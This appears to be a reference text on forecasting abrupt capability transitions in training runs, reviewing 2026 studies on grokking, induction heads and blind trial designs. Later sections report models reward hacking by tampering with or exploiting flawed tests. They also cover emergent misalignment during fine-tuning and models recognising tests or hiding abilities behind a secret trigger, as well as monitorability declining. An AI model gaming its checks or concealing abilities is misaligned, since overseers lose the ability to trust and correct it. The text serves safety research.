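Researchers can also know very different amounts beforehand when they call a choice "preregistered". *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of modular addition, uses the word only for choices made before anyone saw any data. It uses "frozen after development" for choices made on pilot runs and then left unchanged. By that standard, Howe's alarm rule was frozen after development, because he derived its interval from his first 30 runs.

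Registration is most useful when it makes researchers discard a result they could otherwise have claimed. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied a small language model that learns to match pronouns to girls' names and then stops doing so. They predicted how editing the training text would affect this ability, and registered a rule that a prediction would not count if the edit also damaged unrelated abilities. One prediction came true, but the edit damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so they did not count it.

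A registered plan should also state how large an improvement has to be. Chachamovits (2026), in *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, tested whether certain features of a model's internal states help predict when it will give a wrong answer. He required them to raise the AUROC by at least 0.05 over a baseline that used simpler measurements. On 1,136 sealed cases, the AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.800, a score that might have looked like a success without the baseline.

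### A registered test that gave no verdict

Some registered tests end without an answer. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113, in four groups of 16, to test whether the way independently trained networks resemble one another changes once they grok. They measured the overlap between two networks' weights, which is 1 for identical weights and near 0 for unrelated ones.

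Comparing weights directly doesn't work, because two networks can compute exactly the same thing with the neurons within each layer in a different order. The program therefore had to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the overlap.

This step contained an error. Each neuron has its own weights and a bias, a constant added to its input. The program moved the weights but left the biases where they were, so neurons ended up with each other's biases and the reordered network computed something different. A check before the analysis missed the error because it scrambled a network and restored it with the same faulty program. The resulting perfect overlap of 1 showed only that the program could undo its own changes. Comparing the network's outputs before and after reordering would have revealed the error.

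The registered rules also required two calculations of each overlap, one in 32-bit and one in 64-bit arithmetic, to agree to within one part in a million. Every pair failed. Opus and Lu estimate that ordinary rounding errors are about 57 times larger than this tolerance, so the requirement was almost impossible to meet. They still followed the rule and reported the registered outcome as "undetermined".

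The team skipped several other parts of the plan. It didn't measure overlaps in the control networks at matching epochs, so it couldn't rule out that continued training alone changes the overlap. It also didn't do a mandatory calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. When Opus and Lu did this calculation afterwards, their main statistic had no chance of detecting any of the changes they simulated. The spread of the overlaps grew 5.6-fold after grokking, but the faulty reordering could have caused some or all of that increase.

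The plan called for controls with shuffled labels, in which each sum was replaced by another number according to a fixed list. Opus and Lu noticed that a network could still learn this task by adding the numbers and looking up the result. They improved on the plan by giving every pair of numbers its own random label, which left no rule to find. Anyone designing blocked runs could make the same mistake and then count a correct alarm as false.

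### What would a fuller trial look like?

The design below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has run it. It uses four tasks, each with 30 transition runs and 59 blocked runs, or 356 runs in total. If an indicator gave timely warning in all 30 transition runs of a task and no warning in any of the 59 blocked runs, its true hit rate on that task would probably be above 90 percent and its false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

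| Task | 30 transition runs | 59 blocked runs | Remaining clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Extra loss term groups examples by difference | The same term groups examples at random | Slower memorization if the term is strong |
| Sparse parity | Label is the product of the relevant inputs | Label is random | Almost none before the jump |
| Sparse linear map | One fixed table of relevant positions | A new random table for every sequence | Almost none before the first drop |
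| Continuing repetitions | Trap language with repeated passages | Trap language without them | The missing repetition is visible in the data |

The trainers would run every model in a task for the same number of steps and give the logs random names without timestamps. They would need a few spare transition runs, since some seeds may fail. In the addition task, they would also have to keep training the blocked runs long after the trial, because random groups may only delay generalization. The scorer would separately count any network that eventually generalized.

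The indicator builders would receive practice runs from all four tasks and then submit finished code. The indicators could include Xu's commutator defect, Golwala's class-separation ratio, Hennick and Corlouer's heat capacity and Howe's combined alarm for repetitions. The scorer would add one alarm based on the training loss and another that goes off at a fixed step, and would use the practice runs to choose both thresholds. To succeed, an indicator would have to warn earlier than both alarms by a margin set in advance.

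As in the earthquake project, the scorer would run the code, because some indicators need more than a log. The commutator defect, for example, requires the model's weights and batches of its training data, and a builder who saw those batches could tell whether they contained repetition. The scorer would also have to read the code, since a program could pass the repetition task by searching the data for repeated passages, without measuring the model.

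Even an indicator with a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent has only a 9 percent chance of raising no false alarms across all 236 blocked runs. The scorer should therefore report the number of false alarms in each task, with a confidence interval, instead of requiring that there be none. A trial of this size can eliminate poor indicators quickly, but it may not distinguish a very good one from a fairly good one.

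The trial would need little computing time. At the speed of Howe's addition runs, 356 runs would take about 21 hours on his consumer graphics card, an RTX 3080. Training every model to the full length, with the extra loss term where needed, might raise this to about 30 hours. Measuring the class-separation ratio and the commutator defect every 100 steps would add roughly 60 percent to that, so the whole trial might take around 50 hours on one card.

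Other studies suggest similar training times. Opus and Lu trained their 64 networks in about 3.4 hours on one desktop computer. At that rate, 356 runs would take about 19 hours. The smallest networks don't need a graphics card. A typical run of Ootani's 12,000-parameter model took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor and 162 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The repetition task is the least certain part of the estimate, because Howe did all 118 of his language-model runs on the same RTX 3080 but doesn't report how long they took.

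## Do indicators keep working when the recipe, task or model changes?

A developer who has already trained the same model in the same way knows roughly when its abilities appear, so an indicator is most useful for a run that differs from earlier ones. Such runs are also where it is most likely to fail. Howe could test this because he had altered the training in many of his 466 grokking runs. The weight norm is a good predictor of when a network will generalize in ordinary runs, but his alterations disrupted that relationship.

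### The cost of suppressing false alarms

Howe tuned several alarm rules on ordinary runs with handwritten digits, then tested them on the altered runs. A rule based on the weight norm no longer gave any warning. A rule that combined several measurements, which had given 10,400 steps of warning under familiar conditions, also failed. A simpler rule based only on the structure of the network's internal representation still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

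The combined rule failed because of the same measurements that had kept its false alarms down. For example, if ordinary networks generalize only after their norm falls below 40, a rule can avoid many false alarms by ignoring signs of structure while the norm is higher. But if an experimenter holds the norm at 50, the network may still generalize, and the rule will never raise an alarm. The structure-only rule doesn't have this problem but is prone to false alarms in networks that build a lot of structure and still can't generalize.

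As a remedy, Howe combined the structure measurement with a range of norms in which earlier experiments had shown that generalization is possible. This rule missed no transitions and still gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53 percent of the delay before generalization. He took the range from his companion studies rather than fitting it to the tuning runs. But the interventions in those studies had also produced the altered runs, so the test was less independent than one on a new kind of intervention.

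Thresholds also failed to transfer between modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, in either direction. A developer can fix a poor threshold by recalibrating on a few runs of the new task, but that wouldn't fix an indicator like Xu's PC1, which peaked before grokking on one task and kept rising on another.

### From a fixed gap to a proportional one

Howe forecast that induction heads would form 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token alarm, and the forecast passed two blind tests. He then found that halving the learning rate made this gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. If the usual gap is 975 steps, the longer gaps are about 2,200 and 2,300 steps, so the heads would typically form more than 1,000 steps after the forecast interval ended.

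The two changes together also rule out some simple explanations of the gap. If a fixed amount of data had to pass between the alarm and the event, halving the batch size would double the gap, but halving the learning rate would not change it. Howe had registered a rule for deciding which setting determined the gap, and by that rule neither did.

The proportion was much steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84 percent of the time from the start of training to the event. The middle half of the runs fell between 82.5 and 86.5 percent, and all of them between 74 and 90 percent. Howe concludes that the fixed gap had survived the first two blind tests only because their changes hardly affected how long the models took to learn to copy. He replaced it with a proportional range and froze the new rule before testing it:

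$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}}\;\le\;t_{\text{event}}\;\le\;1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the event is forecast to come between steps 5,550 and 6,800, with a central estimate of 5,950. For a slower run with an alarm at step 12,000, the range is 13,320 to 16,320. The old rule would have given 12,825 to 13,125, which ends before the new range begins.

The new range is just wide enough to include all 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,000, it spans 1,250 steps, compared with 300 for the old range. In the 30 runs that Howe first used, the events fell within a span of 1,750 steps, so someone who knew those results could give a forecast nearly as narrow without any alarm. The proportional rule is more useful for a recipe that nobody has run before.

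The 80 runs also mix two kinds of alarm, because Howe used the combined alarm for the trap language instead of the previous-token score alone. Anyone applying the 84 percent figure to new data would first need to work out which alarm is valid for that data.

The third blind test used a learning rate that Howe had not tried before. All five events fell inside the proportional range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new blocked runs produced no false alarms. With only five events, the true coverage could still be as low as about 55 percent.

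Nobody has explained why the fraction is so steady. Howe hypothesizes that other patterns in the data compete with copying for the same weight updates, which would lengthen the whole process proportionally. The fraction may be different for other abilities or architectures.

### What public language models can test

Public language models with saved checkpoints show whether the previous-token head also forms first in models trained on ordinary text. Howe examined five versions of Pythia and one model each from OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of models from the research institute AllenAI. He used the same thresholds as before, 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for the copy advantage. The previous-token head came first in all three families:

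| Model family | Checkpoint before the event | Previous-token score there | Copy advantage there | Event seen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

We would expect this order, because the induction head relies on the previous-token head's output. It doesn't show that an earlier alarm means an earlier event. Testing that would require several runs of the same recipe that reach the event at different times, but these public releases contain only one run per configuration. All five Pythia versions share a batch size and context size and learned to copy by the same checkpoint, so a fixed forecast of 2.1 billion tokens would have been right for all five without any measurement of the model.

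The ten-seed Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied would suit this test better, but widely spaced checkpoints would still limit it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which compares the timing of induction across Pythia, OLMo and the related OLMoE family, documents similar gaps in the available checkpoints.

The Pythia results also raise a doubt about the proportional rule. Howe reports that the alarm came one to eight checkpoints before the event. Early Pythia checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so a lead of two or more checkpoints means the event came at more than twice the alarm step, well outside a range that ends at 1.36. Ordinary text may resemble the trap language, since the previous word helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. If so, the previous-token alarm could go off early in almost any language model. We can't check this by measuring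 a false-alarm rate on the public models, because all of them learned to copy.

### Predicting induction heads from the settings

The equation mentioned earlier, which Aoyama and colleagues fitted to small language models of their own and public models of up to 7 billion parameters, forecasts the timing without measuring the model at all. For batch size $B$ and context size $C$, it gives the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form:

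$$U\approx\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 1,024 tokens per text, this gives about 2,800 steps for 16 texts per batch and about 780 steps for 512. In models that formed induction heads, the share of texts containing repeated word pairs changed how steeply the induction score rose but not when the rise began.

The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation arises because both numbers are the number of steps multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so recipes with large batches tend to have large values for both. The team repeated six configurations with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds.

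The equation predicts the same time for every run of a recipe, so it can't predict which of Howe's 30 identically configured runs will learn to copy first. The previous-token alarm can, but only after most of the training that precedes copying is done.

The equation's constants may not carry over to other models either. Under the equation, halving the batch size should delay induction heads by a factor of 1.3. In Howe's models the gap grew by a factor of 2.35, which under the proportional rule would delay the event by about as much. The equation also has no term for the learning rate, which mattered as much as batch size in Howe's models.

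Aoyama and colleagues' equation also fits OLMo poorly. They excluded OLMo because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, seemed likely to come after the transition. OLMo was trained on about 4 million tokens per step, and for that batch size the equation predicts the transition at roughly 1.3 billion tokens. But the OLMo model that Howe tested still didn't meet his copying criterion at 8 billion. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the equation predicts when the induction score first rises and Howe dated when copying became reliable.

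### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Some of the transitions that developers worry about happen during fine-tuning, when they train a finished model further. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples of one narrow kind makes a model behave badly in general. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an indicator for this on 36 new runs across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

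They began with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They derived a direction for each trait by comparing a model's internal activity when it was instructed to show the trait with its activity when it was instructed to do the opposite. During fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and measured how far its average activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs converted these movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6 percent.

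The indicator missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where the measured rate was above 6 percent, and it wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. But it gave little advance warning, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before misalignment began in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Scoring every checkpoint separately makes an indicator look better at early warning than it is, because each run contributes many checkpoints from after misalignment began, when it is easier to detect.

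None of the 12 runs that stayed below 6 percent set off the alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent. As a more demanding control, the team fine-tuned models on questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in 12 runs and safe answers to the same questions in 12 others. In two of the four models, training on the safe answers shifted internal activity about two thirds as far as training on the dangerous ones, so an alarm based only on the amount of change could have gone off in both groups. The seven-trait indicator missed 6.2 percent of the misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the others.

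The indicator did much worse when the model or the training method changed:

| What changed | Misaligned checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Only the dataset | 1.8 percent |
| Training all the weights, not just a small added set | About 21.5 percent |
| A larger model, Qwen 14B | 100 percent |
| Qwen 14B, after recalibration on its own runs | 16.4 percent |

Training all the weights moved the internal activity to its final level within 10 steps instead of about 60. The indicator still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC above 0.9, so the main problem was the threshold, as it was when Howe changed tasks. On Qwen 14B, a simpler linear version missed 34.5 percent without recalibration. Phi-4, a model of the same size, needed much less adjustment. When the model was already misaligned at the start of fine-tuning, the indicator was unreliable even after recalibration.

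*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared separate training runs with different shares of incorrect data. An internal feature linked to misalignment became active at 5 percent incorrect data, but misaligned answers appeared only at some point between 25 and 75 percent. The feature's activation could prompt a developer to inspect the data. However, evaluations found no misalignment in the 5 percent run, so an alarm there would count as false under the usual scoring rules.

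Any indicator for emergent misalignment should also be compared with progress on the fine-tuning task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps while models learned to write insecure code, and found that on average 93 percent of the task learning came before the misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had reached at least 90 percent of its final skill at a checkpoint that was still safe. An alarm set at 90 percent skill would have given timely warning in those five runs, but it would also go off in every run that learned the task without becoming misaligned.

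### Warnings of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat in three known ways.

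At each checkpoint, the team showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and how it got past them. Two other language models graded the answers. The indicator was the share of solutions for which the model scored high on all three questions. It passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25 percent of attempts at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164.

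That is a lead of 40 steps, but it comes from curves averaged over runs. The team also chose the 0.35 threshold to describe those curves and didn't fix it in advance for a test on new runs. Comparing checkpoints is more informative. Among checkpoints where the model cheated in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, those with a high indicator averaged 37 percent cheating 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with a low indicator.

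The indicator gave less warning when the tests changed. The team took a model that was already cheating, blocked two of its three methods and continued training. The model moved to the remaining method, and a version of the indicator specific to that method rose only 12 to 17 steps before the cheating did. When the team switched to complete tests that the model couldn't cheat, cheating fell from 40 to 3 percent of attempts, but the indicator stayed at about 0.73. After they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. The indicator therefore seems to measure whether the model knows how to cheat, while the reward determines whether it does.

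Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created reward hacking by adding a known bias to the language model that graded answers, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the team measured whether answers with the favored feature also tended to be good. The stronger this association, the earlier hacking usually began, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 across the six runs. The association is a promising early signal, but six runs are few, and computing it requires knowing the grader's bias beforehand.

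### Forecasts made before reinforcement learning begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted reward hacking before the run started. Its simulator tracks the chance that a model will solve, hack or otherwise fail each programming problem. It learns from completed runs how each outcome changes those chances, on the same problem and on others, and then simulates a new recipe step by step. The predicted event is the first step where at least half of the attempts are hacks.

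The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when the event would occur for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median error was 11.3 percent, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same recipe varied so much. The model's initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict when the event would occur.

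The simulator worked across changes in model size, learning rate, problem order and the number of attempts per problem, so it could help a developer choose between recipes. But the new recipes used the same pool of problems as the old ones, and the simulator can only forecast kinds of hacking that occurred in the reference runs.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning would teach a new ability at all. Small models played text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually worked. If it kept failing, the right move was to switch to another tool, which the models had rarely seen done. The results were nearly all-or-nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine.

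The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so a group can teach the new move only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. Before training, the team calculated how many such groups to expect. If a fraction $q$ of attempts at a problem would succeed this way, a group of $N$ attempts contains a success with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Suppose the new move is needed in 5 percent of problems and succeeds there in 2 percent of attempts. If 102,400 attempts are split into groups of four, there are 25,600 groups. Of these, 1,280 are on problems that need the move, and about 99 of those should contain a success. If the same attempts are split into groups of 256, there are only 400 groups. Of these, 20 are on problems that need the move, and nearly all of those should contain a success. In the experiments, nine of ten runs with groups of four learned to switch, compared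 with one of ten with groups of 256.

Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning the move, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance. The team then changed the recipe in twelve ways and did 910 more runs. The expected number of successful groups still predicted learning better than the number of problems or attempts did, but the number needed for a 50% chance changed. For example, a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold. A single formula fitted across recipes could predict a recipe left out of the fit if its settings lay between those of the others, but not if they lay outside that range.

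## What would have to be shown before frontier developers could rely on an indicator?

Howe's alarm for induction heads is the best-tested indicator so far, but it covers one harmless ability in small models. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, would have to rely on an alarm in a single very expensive run, possibly for an ability that no earlier model had. Howe lists the main gaps: most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, nobody has blocked runs at large scale, and any change to the training recipe can invalidate a rule. The alarm would also have to work on models that behave differently when tested, and the developer would have to decide in advance how to respond to it.

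### What developers test now

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use safety frameworks to name in advance the abilities, such as helping people with basic technical skills build biological weapons, that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. They also set out how and when they will test for these abilities and how the results will affect their decisions. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and the testers compare their success.

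Such tests show whether an ability is present, so a developer has to repeat them often enough to catch it early. The first frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, set testing intervals in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Anthropic also aimed to leave a sixfold margin between its warning level and the dangerous level.

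These intervals are too wide for an indicator like Howe's. His induction event typically comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step, and computation within a run grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If each measurement comes at $r$ times the step of the one before, the chance that one falls between the alarm and the event is about

$$\frac{\ln 1.19}{\ln r}$$

The chance that a measurement falls in a typical gap is 25 percent if measurements are spaced at doublings, 13 percent at fourfold intervals and 10 percent at sixfold ones. To be sure of one, a developer would need about 27 measurements between the first hundredth of the run and its end, or about 43 to cover the shortest gap Howe observed.

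Anthropic has since moved away from a fixed sequence of tests. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, then a decision about the model's capabilities. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centers on risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. When Anthropic introduced version 3, it planned to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also said that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. That ambiguity makes a safety margin hard to define, because nobody can measure the distance to a threshold without knowing where it is.

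The latest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers automated monitoring of models during training. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A reliable indicator would help with that problem.

### A precursor for the ability that matters

Howe could build his alarm because researchers already knew that a previous-token head has to form before an induction head. Researchers can use his benchmark to score other candidate precursors, but they have to find those candidates some other way.

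If some model already has the ability, researchers can work backward to find what produced it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the main technique, activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component helps determine the answer. Once they know which components matter, they can look through earlier checkpoints to see which formed first. They can then prevent that component from forming in new training runs and check whether the ability still appears.

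A quicker method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the model's internal activity. But Kendiukhov warns that a probe may pick up information the model never uses, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own instead of reading it from the model. Patching avoids the first problem but takes a lot of manual work. Neither method helps with an ability that no model has shown yet, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

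Early behavior is a poor substitute for a precursor. Howe's models got slightly better at copying before the main jump, but the timing of this improvement had almost no relation to the timing of the jump, with a rank correlation of −0.03. An alarm based on the first rise in the induction score did much better in the trap language, with a rank correlation of 0.988, a lead of 550 steps and no false alarms. A developer that knew the mechanism could therefore do without the precursor, but it would get much less warning than the 1,900 steps that Howe's combined alarm gave.

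Developers might also forecast a trait during reinforcement learning from the training pressures that favor it, without knowing the circuit behind it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. Researchers would still have to score such forecasts for lead time and false alarms.

### Blocked runs large enough to matter

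Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing that a frontier developer could take from his work. The difficulty is cost. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. Taking $10^{26}$ as a round figure for a frontier run, we can price the 30 transition runs and 59 blocked runs from the trial design above:

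| Operations per small run | Size relative to the frontier run | Cost of all 89 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 1/10,000 | 0.9 percent of the frontier run |
| $10^{23}$ | 1/1,000 | 8.9 percent |
| $10^{24}$ | 1/100 | 89 percent |
| $10^{26}$ | Full size | 89 times the frontier run |

A developer might accept the 8.9 percent, but those runs would still be a thousand times smaller than the model it cares about. The same ordinary runs could be used for several abilities, but each additional ability would need its own blocked runs, adding another 5.9 percent each time.

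Blocking a broad ability is also harder than blocking copying. A model might learn to find security flaws from ordinary programming text, so removing everything written about security might only delay the ability. Removing all programming text would probably block it, but would also produce a very different model, and an indicator could separate the blocked models from the others just by picking up those wider differences.

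Blocking may be easier in reinforcement learning, where the developer controls the reward. In the reward hacking experiments by Beigi and colleagues, cheating nearly disappeared when the team switched to tests that the model couldn't cheat. A developer could start many short runs from the same model and the same problems, half with flawed tests and half with sound ones. These runs would take much less compute than repeating all of training. But they would cover only what the model learns during reinforcement learning, and a model that had already learned how to cheat might trigger the indicator in both groups.

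### The same rule at several sizes

Since full-size trials aren't feasible, a developer would have to show that an indicator keeps working as models grow. The evidence from induction heads is somewhat encouraging. Kendiukhov recounts that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found the abrupt transition in every one with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. After the transition, models of every size also got about the same benefit from earlier text, roughly 0.4 nats.

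But an indicator can stop working at a different model size even when the transition still occurs there. Nghiem and colleagues' misalignment indicator missed every misaligned checkpoint when they moved it to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it.

A sensible test would use several model sizes, for example four, each with ten times the computation of the one before. Researchers would set the rule using the two smallest sizes and test it blind on the third, then refit it on all three and test it on the fourth. If the best alarm thresholds for the first three sizes were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, researchers could forecast 0.16 for the next, but if they were 0.10, 0.25 and 0.08, there would be no basis for choosing a value.

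Only a few runs would use the largest models. Three correct forecasts out of three are compatible with a true success rate of 37 percent, so tests on these models could show that an indicator fails but not that it is reliable. Applying the indicator to the frontier model itself would still be an extrapolation.

### Recipes that keep changing

Even a rule that passed at every size would be valid only for the training recipe used in the tests, and frontier recipes change quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. If he is right, a new frontier model usually differs from the last one in training method as well as size.

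Some of these changes come after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports, using Kaplan's figures, that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An indicator that tracked only pretraining would have shown almost no difference between the three models.

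Other changes affect pretraining itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This suggests that something important in the training changed, though part of the acceleration could be an artifact of a small test set.

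The training data may matter most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These are small models, but the result raises a concern about Howe's approach, because a change of language alone set off his simple alarm in every blocked run.

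A developer's best available option is to recertify the alarm before each large run. It would train a small fleet of models with the new recipe, including blocked runs and traps, and test the frozen rule on them. A small fleet couldn't measure the rule's accuracy precisely, but a badly broken rule would usually fail the test. Howe recommends recertifying after any change that could alter how long the ability takes to emerge. That includes changes to the learning rate and batch size, so a frontier company would probably have to recertify for nearly every new model.

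### Models that behave differently under test

A frontier model may recognize a test and respond differently from how it would in ordinary use, which isn't a concern when testing whether a small transformer can copy text. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside body that tests frontier models before release, is also finding them harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

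These findings concern finished models, and an indicator that reads attention patterns or parameters during training doesn't depend on visible reasoning. But Howe's combined alarm also requires an early behavioral sign of the ability. If a model withheld that sign, the alarm would not go off. Dropping the requirement would bring back the false alarms it was meant to prevent.

Developers can reduce the problem of hidden abilities by measuring the probability a model gives to a correct answer, or by fine-tuning a copy of the model to show what it can do. Neither method is certain to work, so developers also need to test the indicator on models with hidden abilities.

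An experimenter could deliberately build models that hide an ability. For example, a small transformer could learn to continue repeated passages only when the text begins with a secret marker. Without the marker, it would look like a model that can't copy. A good indicator should still go off before the hidden ability forms, even if its measurements never include the marker. The scorer would have to test the model with the marker to find out when the ability formed, or would count correct alarms as false. Success would be encouraging, but a frontier model might hide an ability in a way no experimenter had thought to build.

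### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer can try to predict the result of a large run from smaller models, instead of watching the run itself. *Predicting emergent capabilities by finetuning* (Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more fine-tuning data it appears in even weaker ones. By measuring this shift for several amounts of data, the developer can estimate when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

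As a made-up example, suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to solve a task once their pretraining loss falls below 2.6. With 1,000 examples, the loss must fall below 2.4, and with 100, below 2.2. If the pattern continues, a model that sees only ten examples in its prompt will need a loss of about 2.0. A developer whose best model is at 2.3 could then expect the ability to appear after the loss falls by about another 0.3. In some of their tests, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the models they used to make the prediction.

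This route doesn't require a known precursor, and it gives a warning before the expensive run starts, but it requires training examples of the ability. It forecasts the level of pretraining loss at which the change will happen, not the step in a particular run, so random variation between seeds can still make the forecast wrong.

Later work also forecasts from runs that use less compute, but applies the method to other stages, as Deng and colleagues did with their reward hacking simulator.

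OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that frontier developers use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, to compare models and inform safety standards. Kaplan agrees that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that the reinforcement learning that follows does not change it.

Loss can be a poor guide to ability. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's curve. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the curve. Developers could therefore forecast loss accurately and still not know when dangerous abilities would appear.

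Directly extrapolating capability scores can also fail, because progress can speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A forecast fitted to the years before those models would have been too low.

The two routes work best together. Developers can use a forecast across sizes to identify which abilities are plausible in the next run, and so which precursors to watch. The forecast can also make an alarm more credible. Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If 1 percent of runs gain the ability, an alarm is right 14 percent of the time, but if the forecast has raised that chance to 30 percent, an alarm is right 87 percent of the time.

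### Can small-model transitions validate anything?

Some people doubt that evidence from small models is relevant at all, because the transitions studied in them are so simple. Grokking modular addition means learning one rule, and an induction head is one mechanism, whereas carrying out a cyberattack takes many skills, which a model may acquire at different times.

Suppose an attack requires five skills, and a model learns them abruptly at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. A test that gives credit for each skill would show steady progress, while a test of the whole attack would show none until a jump at step 50,000. An indicator that detects each new skill would go off five times, and the last alarm would look the same as the first four. With hundreds of skills, the alarms would come too close together to tell apart. An indicator could therefore pass every small-model trial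 and still not show when a model becomes able to carry out the whole attack.

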